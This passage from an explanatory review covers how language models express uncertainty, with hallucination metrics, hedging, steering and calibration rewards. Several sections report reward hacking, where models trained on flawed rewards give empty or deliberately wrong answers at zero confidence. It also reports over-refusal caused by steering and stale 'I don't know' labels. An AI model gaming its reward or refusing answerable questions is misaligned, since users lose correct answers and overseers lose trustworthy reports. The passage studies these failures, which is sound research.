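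A model with a lower rate is not necessarily more reliable than Fable 5.2. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that gives the same number of wrong answers but fewer correct ones.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 20% |
| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 23% |

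The hypothetical model has the lower hallucination rate, but a user who receives a full answer from it is more likely to be misled. A model's hallucination rate also rises when it learns to correctly answer questions it used to decline, because the denominator shrinks while the number of errors stays the same.

Neither number measures calibration, because the formula does not use confidence. Suppose Fable 5.2 had added "I am 87% sure" to all 91 of its answers, right and wrong. Its stated confidence would match its accuracy. If it had added "I am certain" instead, it would be overconfident, but its hallucination rate would still be 57%. A calibration test would have to record the confidence that came with each answer, and no current figure on the benchmark's page does so.

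### Does reasoning before answering help?

The evidence is divided on whether reasoning improves a model's stated confidence, partly because studies compare different things. Reasoning might help by letting the model detect uncertainty before it answers.

The favourable evidence comes from a prompting experiment in *MetaFaith*, which tested five ordinary models on three sets of factual questions. Some prompts contained worked examples of hedged answers, and others contained examples that also included step-by-step reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised cMFG for all five models, by 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.02 or 0.03 for the rest. These gains are small, and the researchers had picked the best of several wordings for each type of prompt. The experiment also provides little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

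Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with versions of each that other researchers had trained to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They tested both pairs on AIME and SuperGPQA, using two estimates of confidence. Faithfulness was lower for the trained versions in all eight comparisons, by between 0.12 and 0.29.

Decisiveness fell most for Llama on SuperGPQA, from 0.80 to 0.46, while the model's confidence as measured by RCC rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Training had taught the model to question and correct itself in writing, but its word probabilities did not reflect that doubt. Its answers were unfaithful because they were too cautious, whereas the usual complaint about chatbots is that they sound too confident.

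It is less clear whether this matters to users. A phrase such as "wait, let me check" may prompt useful checking without expressing low confidence. The scores also cover the trace, but a user who reads only the final answer may never see the hesitation.

Imitating traces does not always have this effect. Gani and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B, which has its own reasoning training, with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which started from the same base model but learned from traces of the full DeepSeek-R1. With DeepConf used to estimate confidence, the model trained on R1's traces scored much higher on cMFG*, with 0.79 against 0.55 on HLE and 0.79 against 0.59 on LegalBench. It sounded more decisive and was less confident internally, which brought its wording closer to its confidence. The result of such training seems to depend on the starting model and the wording of the traces, not on reasoning itself.

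Most of the evidence suggests that the confidence models express does not match their accuracy well. A 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, cited by Gani and colleagues, found that reasoning made models more confident in their answers to multiple-choice questions, even when they were wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning versions of two models were less likely than the originals to abstain on unanswerable questions.

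A more recent check comes from Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis lists at three levels of effort. From the High to the Max setting, right answers rise from 77% to 79% and the main score rises from 64 to 67. The published figures are rounded, but they imply that the share of wrong answers stays at about 12% or 13% and the hallucination rate stays between about 57% and 59%. The extra effort apparently helped the model find a few more answers but made it no better at declining the questions it still could not answer.

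The table sets out the main results according to the standard that each test used.

| What was tested | Models | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging in answers to 10 datasets | 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 | Intrinsic confidence | cMFG of 0.36 to 0.54 unprompted, 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompts |
| Stability of hedge phrases | 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model's own usage | Average error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets |
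| Wording of reasoning steps | DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B | Intrinsic confidence | Average cMFG* of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the estimate |
| Wording of reasoning steps on HLE | DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B | Correct answers | Decisiveness of 0.68 and 0.55, accuracy of 6% and 11% |
| Answering or declining factual questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Correct answers | 79% right, about 12% wrong |
| Wrong answers as a share of all failures | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Correct answers | 4% |

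## How far do prompting, fine-tuning and steering get?

Developers can change how a model expresses uncertainty without reinforcement learning by writing a better prompt, fine-tuning the model on hedged answers, steering its internal activity while it answers, or editing the answer afterwards. Published methods of each kind improved the wording of answers in their own tests, but those tests used different models and measures, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods.

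### Prompts that ask for self-assessment

In the benchmark from *MetaFaith*, simply asking models to hedge helped only modestly. The prompting method of the same name uses longer instructions, which another model writes. Researchers give GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "master prompt" that asks for instructions following one of three strategies:

- The model writes intermediate "meta-thoughts" about its own confidence before it answers.
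- The instructions describe the model as an agent with high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that it is good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.
- The instructions combine this description with examples of hedging language.

A developer puts the result in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. This requires no training and no access to the model's weights.

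The third strategy became the main version. Across ten datasets, it raised models' average cMFG by up to 0.30 over a plain prompt and up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. The largest relative gain was 61%. Twenty versions of the instructions gave similar scores, so the exact wording mattered little.

The researchers also tested the two ingredients separately on PopQA. The table gives cMFG for instructions written by GPT-4o.

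| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples | Description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The metacognitive description helps, but hedging examples alone produce between about half and four-fifths of the full gain, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to self-monitoring. No score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model can get by always expressing 50% confidence, so the scores do not prove that the models hedged the answers that needed it.

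In 83% of comparisons, people preferred MetaFaith replies to replies from a model simply asked to hedge. *MetaFaith* reports that the method largely preserves accuracy, but Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *MetaFaith*, write that it reduces accuracy. The *MetaFaith* finding is based on a comparison with the simple request to hedge, which would miss any loss that both prompts cause. The method also depends on how well a model follows instructions.

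### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

FUT builds the hedges into the model, so the user's prompt doesn't have to ask for them. Eikema and colleagues created the training data as follows:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. A second model compares each answer with the other nine. The share that does not contradict it is the model's confidence in that answer.
3. A table converts the confidence into a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
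4. Another model works the hedge into the answer, or a template adds a sentence such as "It is likely."

They then fine-tuned the model on all ten hedged answers to each question. Suppose seven answers name one director and three name another. Each of the seven matches six of the other nine, giving a confidence of 0.67 and the hedge "likely". Each of the three matches two of the other nine, giving 0.22 and "unlikely". Training on all ten keeps the original proportions, whereas training on only the most common answer would make the model more consistent and so change the confidence that the hedge was meant to report.

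When the hedges were worked into the sentence, cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B and from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo 2 13B reached 0.78 and scored almost as well on two other factual question sets. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence worked less well. The scoring method probably favours FUT somewhat, because the judge's prompt used the same hedge phrases as the training data.

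The method needs no correct answers and takes little computing time, about 15 hours to create the data and 2.5 hours to fine-tune a model on one high-end processor. In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a plain prompt, and by 3.0 to 6.6 points compared with a prompt that asked for hedges.

The wording is also repetitive. One answer reads "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", and all ten published samples for two questions begin with "It is". Liu and colleagues criticise these sentences as unnatural and argue that fixed templates limit how well the method generalises.

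FUT's table causes a more serious problem at the low end of the scale, where it converts a confidence of 0.10 or less into "impossible". The fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B applied that word to 34% of its own PopQA answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. If a model's samples are spread across many candidate names, the right one may appear only once in ten samples. Calling that answer impossible tells the reader to rule it out, whereas "this is only a guess" would convey low confidence without a false claim. The faithfulness score does not penalise this, because it rewards any wording that sounds as unsure as the samples are inconsistent.

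### Steering the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes in each of its layers while processing text. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a pattern in them that controls how uncertain an answer sounds. They collected the questions that a model answered most hesitantly and those it answered most firmly. In each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question for both groups and subtracted one average from the other:

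direction = average for hesitant answers − average for firm answers

Adding this direction to the activations made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made the model hedge less. A direction calculated from one dataset also worked on two others.

To decide how far to shift the activations, they compared how uncertain the model sounds with its semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy is zero if all the samples mean the same thing. With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is:

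strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

If the samples give a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and the wording conveys only 0.1, the steering strength is the difference, 0.7, subject to a maximum. If the difference is negative, the method does not change the activations, so it can add missing hedges but not remove unnecessary ones.

Before steering, almost every wrong answer sounded confident. Steering cut these confident errors by about 30% on average. The table shows percentages of all questions, averaged over three datasets.

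| Model | Wrong before | Wrong and confident after | Wrong but hedged after | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Much of the improvement from steering came from refusals, although Ji and colleagues present it as a way to produce nuanced hedges instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, but only 3.4 points of that became hedged errors. The other 6.7 points came from fewer wrong answers overall, as the model declined more questions. Right answers fell by only about 1 to 2 points.

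As a control, the researchers shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations in random directions. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, this cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as low as the 19.0% reached with the uncertainty direction. On the other two datasets, the uncertainty direction was far more effective than a random one.

The direction may also mix hesitant wording with properties of the questions, because the two groups contained different questions and those in the hesitant group were probably harder. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing answers in which the model stated different levels of confidence about the same question.

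Steering requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial model through an ordinary interface can't use it. It also requires sampling several answers to each question, unless a probe estimates the uncertainty instead. On TriviaQA, using a probe reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors only from 23.3% to 22.3%. All of these tests used short answers.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

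Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. They try to match the wording to the accuracy of the answers, whereas the other methods try to match it to the model's intrinsic confidence.

They represent a hedge such as "likely" with a Beta distribution rather than a single value such as 0.70, because readers interpret the same hedge differently. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the average confidence that readers take from the hedge. The sum a + b, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more closely. The researchers used three language models as the readers and checked them against human ratings.

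In the version that worked best, the method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group has 14 answers, then a is 14, b is 6 and the mean is 0.70.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects the mean. If answers with a mean of 0.70 are right only half the time, it lowers the mean to about 0.50.
3. The system searches a list of hedges for the five whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
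4. Another model rewrites the answer using these hedges.

The correction in the second step helps a reader who wants to know whether the answer is true. But a model that gives the same answer 14 times in 20 (70%) now sounds only 50% confident, so its wording is less faithful to its intrinsic confidence.

The paper's own measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), also concerns truth, despite its name. It measures how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning whether the answer was right. The calculation adds 1 to a if the answer was right, or 1 to b if it was wrong, and compares the new distribution with the original:

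FD = (a + b) × KL(new distribution, original distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower FD is better. The table applies the formula to three invented hedges, and its last column gives the average FD for answers that are right 80% of the time.

| Mean | Concentration | FD if right | FD if wrong | Average FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
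| 0.8 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.12 | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 0.38 |

FD penalises a misleading hedge slightly more when readers agree on what it means, as Yeh and colleagues intended. But the hedge that conveys 70% scores better on average than the one that conveys the correct 80%, so FD rewards overly cautious wording. The paper does not discuss this weakness.

The method reduced FD by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58% when the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same dataset. A result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, also fits the weakness in FD. A correction fitted to a different dataset reduced FD more than one fitted to MMLU (44% compared with 22%), but reduced calibration error less (30% compared with 50%). An overcautious correction would produce this pattern, although Yeh and colleagues attribute such cases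 to the target dataset having too little consistent bias to learn from.

The costs are 20 samples for each question, a rewriting step, and a set of questions with known answers to fit the correction.

### Why fixed labels go stale

Even accurate uncertainty labels can become wrong during fine-tuning, because they describe what the model knew when researchers created them, and training can change what it knows. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox". Suppose a model cannot name a film's director, so researchers label the question "I don't know". If the model learns the name during training, the label then teaches it to say it doesn't know something it does. The model can also forget a fact during training, in which case a label with a confident answer teaches it to sound sure of something it no longer knows.

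*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured such changes by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then retesting it on MMLU. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Many of these rises may have been too small to make the answer reliable, but they show that even training on familiar material can make labels inaccurate. To address this, the researchers first ran a trial round of training, then left out the "I don't know" labels for questions on which the model improved.

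Stale labels can make a model refuse questions it could answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on fixed "I don't know" labels. Wrong answers on a set of search questions fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, but right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%. Stale labels are probably not the only cause. Zhu and colleagues point out that very similar questions can receive opposite labels, which also teaches a model to refuse too often.

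FUT's labels can become outdated in the same way. If a name appears in 3 of 10 samples when researchers create the data but in 9 of 10 after later training, the label "unlikely" is no longer faithful. FUT itself changed the model's answers very little, so the risk comes mainly from reusing its data after other training. MetaFaith doesn't use such labels, and steering with fresh samples measures the model's uncertainty for each question.

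Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels by measuring confidence during training. GRPO already samples several answers to each question, and researchers can count how many of them agree. For the same question, the reward can favour a stated confidence of 20% when 2 of 10 answers agree early in training, and 90% when 9 of 10 agree later. Liu and colleagues chose GRPO partly because the same samples can be used both to train the model and to measure its confidence.

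The new estimates are current but still noisy. *REIN* (2026), a method that trains models to abstain, treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one sampled answer is correct. The paper notes that the result depends on the number of samples and how the model generates them. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, 8 samples will contain no correct answer 43% of the time. With 32 samples, that falls to about 3%, but there are four times as many answers to generate and check.

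## How are rewards for stated confidence built?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to report its confidence as a number, provided the reward depends on both the number and the answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with this reward and then had it state its confidence in each answer. Nearly all the stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, but only 63% of the answers were right.

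### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Their alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. If c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model earns:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

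For an answer whose true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term penalizes any gap between the stated confidence c and the true chance p of being right, so the expected reward is highest when c = p. It then equals p², so answers that are more likely to be right still get a higher expected reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance and stating 30% would lower the expected reward to 0.09.

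The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% but only 0.40 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

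### When a wrong answer pays

For any given answer, a proper scoring rule gives the model the highest expected reward when it states its true confidence, but the rule can also reward a bad answer more than a good one. Suppose developers drop the reward for correctness and keep only the Brier penalty. A model that honestly reports a probability p of being correct then expects a reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for a 60% answer. An answer that is sure to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, gets 0, the highest possible reward. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer questions, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

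Adding the reward for correctness back does not always solve the problem. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the model receives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With 1 point added for correctness, an honest model expects:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

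Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and prove a test for it. A reward based on a proper scoring rule is safe if, as the stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, since both earn 0. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer stated at 0% earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. Answers with honestly stated confidence then have a negative expected reward whenever their chance of being right is below 50%. The logarithmic version also fails, because its ln c term makes the reward for a right answer fall without limit as the stated confidence c approaches zero.

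The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For this version, they removed two passages at random from each question, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
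| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because a model gains most from giving up on the questions it is least likely to get right. Late in training, some replies were only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

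How much a flawed reward harms a model depends on the task. On difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty and the logarithmic version both drove accuracy to almost zero, but with the original HotpotQA passages they lowered it by about one percentage point or less. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results from the logarithmic version. When asked to guess the next draw from five options in an artificial task, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time. On HotpotQA, their larger model still reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They suspect the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

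One remedy is to give the logarithmic score less weight. At a weight of about 0.19, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1 in 75, and Tan and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking.

A reward can also pass the test and still train a model poorly. Another of their rewards, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is safe in theory. But on the difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with it reached only 33% accuracy on the easy group, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The proof shows which behaviour gets the highest reward, but training may not reach that behaviour.

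### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight passages. A third of the questions had both passages needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated a confidence. The table compares this model with the same model before this training, a version trained only for correctness, and a separate 7B classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-trained version was right. The last three columns average over six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

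| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

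RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets it did better than every alternative, but its calibration error was still large, at 0.21. When the model answered the same question several times on these datasets, the average confidences of its different answers often added up to more than 1, even though only one of them could be right.

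The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write one only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113, so a developer could keep most of the benefit with less than half the text.

RLCR's advantage over the classifier did not extend to mathematical problems when both were trained on mathematics. Their calibration error was the same (0.10), but the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.78 after brief fine-tuning on worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but the resulting model lost accuracy outside mathematics, partly because it sometimes found the right answer and wrote an unrelated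 number in its place. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

*RL-ARC* builds on the same reward and adds the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score without any reward for correctness, a combination that would normally teach a model to answer wrongly. To prevent this, the researchers hold the model's answer fixed once it is written and train only how the model generates the confidence that follows, so it cannot increase its reward by choosing a worse answer.

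The logarithmic score is proper for the same reason as the Brier score. The expected reward, p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), is highest at c = p, the only point where its slope, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero. But the logarithmic score penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. When an answer is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so the researchers limit the confidence used in the calculation to between 0.001 and 0.999.

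They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and had it state its confidence from 0 to 10. They then tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) without further training.

| Dataset | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

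Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. As with RLCR, results were best on the kind of question used in training. On CommonsenseQA, the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence was as far from its accuracy as before.

Freezing the answers means the model can't learn to answer better while it learns to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues built a similar system with the Brier score, starting from their correctness-trained model. The system kept that model's accuracy and reached a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the earlier training may have left a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

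### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A reward can also teach a model when to abstain. In the scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the developer chooses. Answering pays on average if:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

This simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance would score −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

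Under GRPO, this can give an honest "I don't know" a positive advantage, whereas a right-or-wrong reward made it negative. In the earlier example of four replies to a hard question, a lucky right guess, two wrong guesses and an "I don't know" now earn 1, −3, −3 and 0 with t = 0.75. The average is −1.25, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.25. The lucky guess still has the largest advantage (+2.25), but over many such questions the negative advantages of the wrong guesses outweigh it.

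Damani and colleagues trained a system of this kind for comparison with RLCR. It earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". These rewards are equivalent to the scheme above with t = 0.5, because subtracting 0.5 from each and doubling the results gives 1, −1 and 0. On HotpotQA, the system reached 62.1% accuracy, the same as RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness and 0.03 for RLCR.

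That comparison is somewhat unfair to abstention because the researchers, to obtain a confidence for every question, told the model never to abstain during the test. The results therefore don't show how well it can choose which questions to decline, but they do show that learning to abstain barely taught it to state a confidence. Training with a single threshold teaches a model only which side of the threshold an answer falls on, so it isn't rewarded for distinguishing 55% from 95%. Damani and colleagues also warn that a model may stop attempting difficult questions and so never learn to solve them. In GRPO, if every sampled reply to a question is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

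Combining many thresholds removes the first limitation. Stating a confidence of 70% can be treated as answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues proved that adding up the resulting rewards, with any non-negative weight on each threshold, produces a confidence reward that gives the model no incentive to make deliberate errors. RLCR's reward is one of these, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t. For a stated confidence c, the total is 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model on abstention decisions at every threshold, and users can apply their own threshold afterwards.

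Neither kind of reward determines what a model should do when the question can't be answered from the information given. Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should state "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero.

### Scoring each sentence of a long answer

One number is of little use for a biography in which the birthplace is right and the list of prizes is invented. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with retrieved evidence and gives it a factuality score f, also rescaled to between 0 and 1. The core of the reward is the average over all sentences of:

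f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

This reward extends the logarithmic score to partly correct sentences. If a sentence's degree of correctness, f, is 0.8, the best confidence to state is 0.8. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of the original model did the fact-checking, which avoided paying for a stronger checker at every step.

The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B when it wrote its own answers. The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of topics that people raised in chats with AI systems. LUQ is an earlier method that estimates confidence by comparing several sampled answers.

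| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 21.5% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.1% | 26.1% | 27.8% |
| GRPO | 8.2% | 11.1% | 5.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the fact-checker's scores as its confidences, so the gap between the last two rows suggests that the reward itself helped. The trained model was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it did not need extra samples. GPT-4o produced the test scores, and its judgments of 312 sentences had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' judgments.

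In theory, this reward has the weakness that Tan and colleagues describe, because the model could gain by writing obvious falsehoods and labelling them as false. In the reward's published code, stating the right confidence earns up to 31.6 points, while the bonus for factual sentences is at most 1.5. A false sentence marked with a confidence of 0 earns about 31.6 points. A sentence with a 60% chance of being entirely true, marked 6, earns about 28.0 on average.

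Zhang and colleagues checked the length, factuality and variety of the trained models' answers, read 100 samples for each method and found no sign of reward hacking. They also penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which probably kept it from changing strategy drastically. The theoretical incentive to hack the reward would matter more in longer training or with a weaker penalty.

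### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Unlike the rewards described so far, RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback) needs no answer key or fact-checker, because it rewards the answers in which the model is most confident. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) have a model write ten solutions to each problem, each starting with a different token. For every token of the final answer, they take the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates, then average the gaps. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.50 and 0.45 give only 0.05, so a fairly probable token can still count as uncertain. They rank the ten solutions by this score and train the model to prefer those at the top.

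RLSF's results depend on the training algorithm. With PPO, accuracy rose in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and calibration error fell in four. For the small model Phi-2, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 54.5% to 61.1%, and calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.20. With DPO, calibration error rose in five of the six combinations. The claim that RLSF improves calibration therefore holds only for the PPO version, and even there not in every case.

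RLSF rewards a model for being confident, whereas RLCR rewards it for reporting its confidence accurately. van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce confident errors and that repeated rounds could make the model drift. A simpler internal reward illustrates the risk. A model samples eight solutions and earns 1 for each one that agrees with the majority and 0 for the others. If five solutions share the same wrong answer, the average reward is 0.625. Each of those five then has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.375, and the other three have −0.625, even if one of them is right. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so the next round starts with a larger majority for it.

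In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three internal rewards, all of which favour replies made of high-probability words. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy usually rose for about the first 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, but a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Models already fine-tuned to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

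The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format, and only slightly from better reasoning. Meanwhile, words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. *No Free Lunch* links this to the later decline, because these words often mark the points where a model reconsiders a step. The model is usually uncertain about its next word at those points, so a reward for certainty discourages it from reconsidering.

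*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) confirmed the pattern, finding a rise followed by a fall with every internal reward it tested. The early gains depended on whether the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and training mostly amplified the answers the model had favoured from the start. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. It attributes the collapse to spillover between problems, where reinforcing an answer to one question also shifts the answers to others. That would explain why more data, which normally makes training safer, can make this kind of training less stable.

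### Truth or the model's own state?

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and LoVeC all compare stated confidence with correctness, so they aim at factual calibration. Faithful calibration compares stated confidence with the model's intrinsic confidence, and the two targets can require different numbers. Suppose a model repeats its answer in 95% of samples for each question in a group, but only 70% of those answers are right. If the model can't tell which answers are right, RLCR gives the highest average reward for stating 70%, and stating 95% lowers that average by 0.25², or about 0.06 points per question. But the faithfulness score is 1 for stating 95% and 0.75 for stating 70%.

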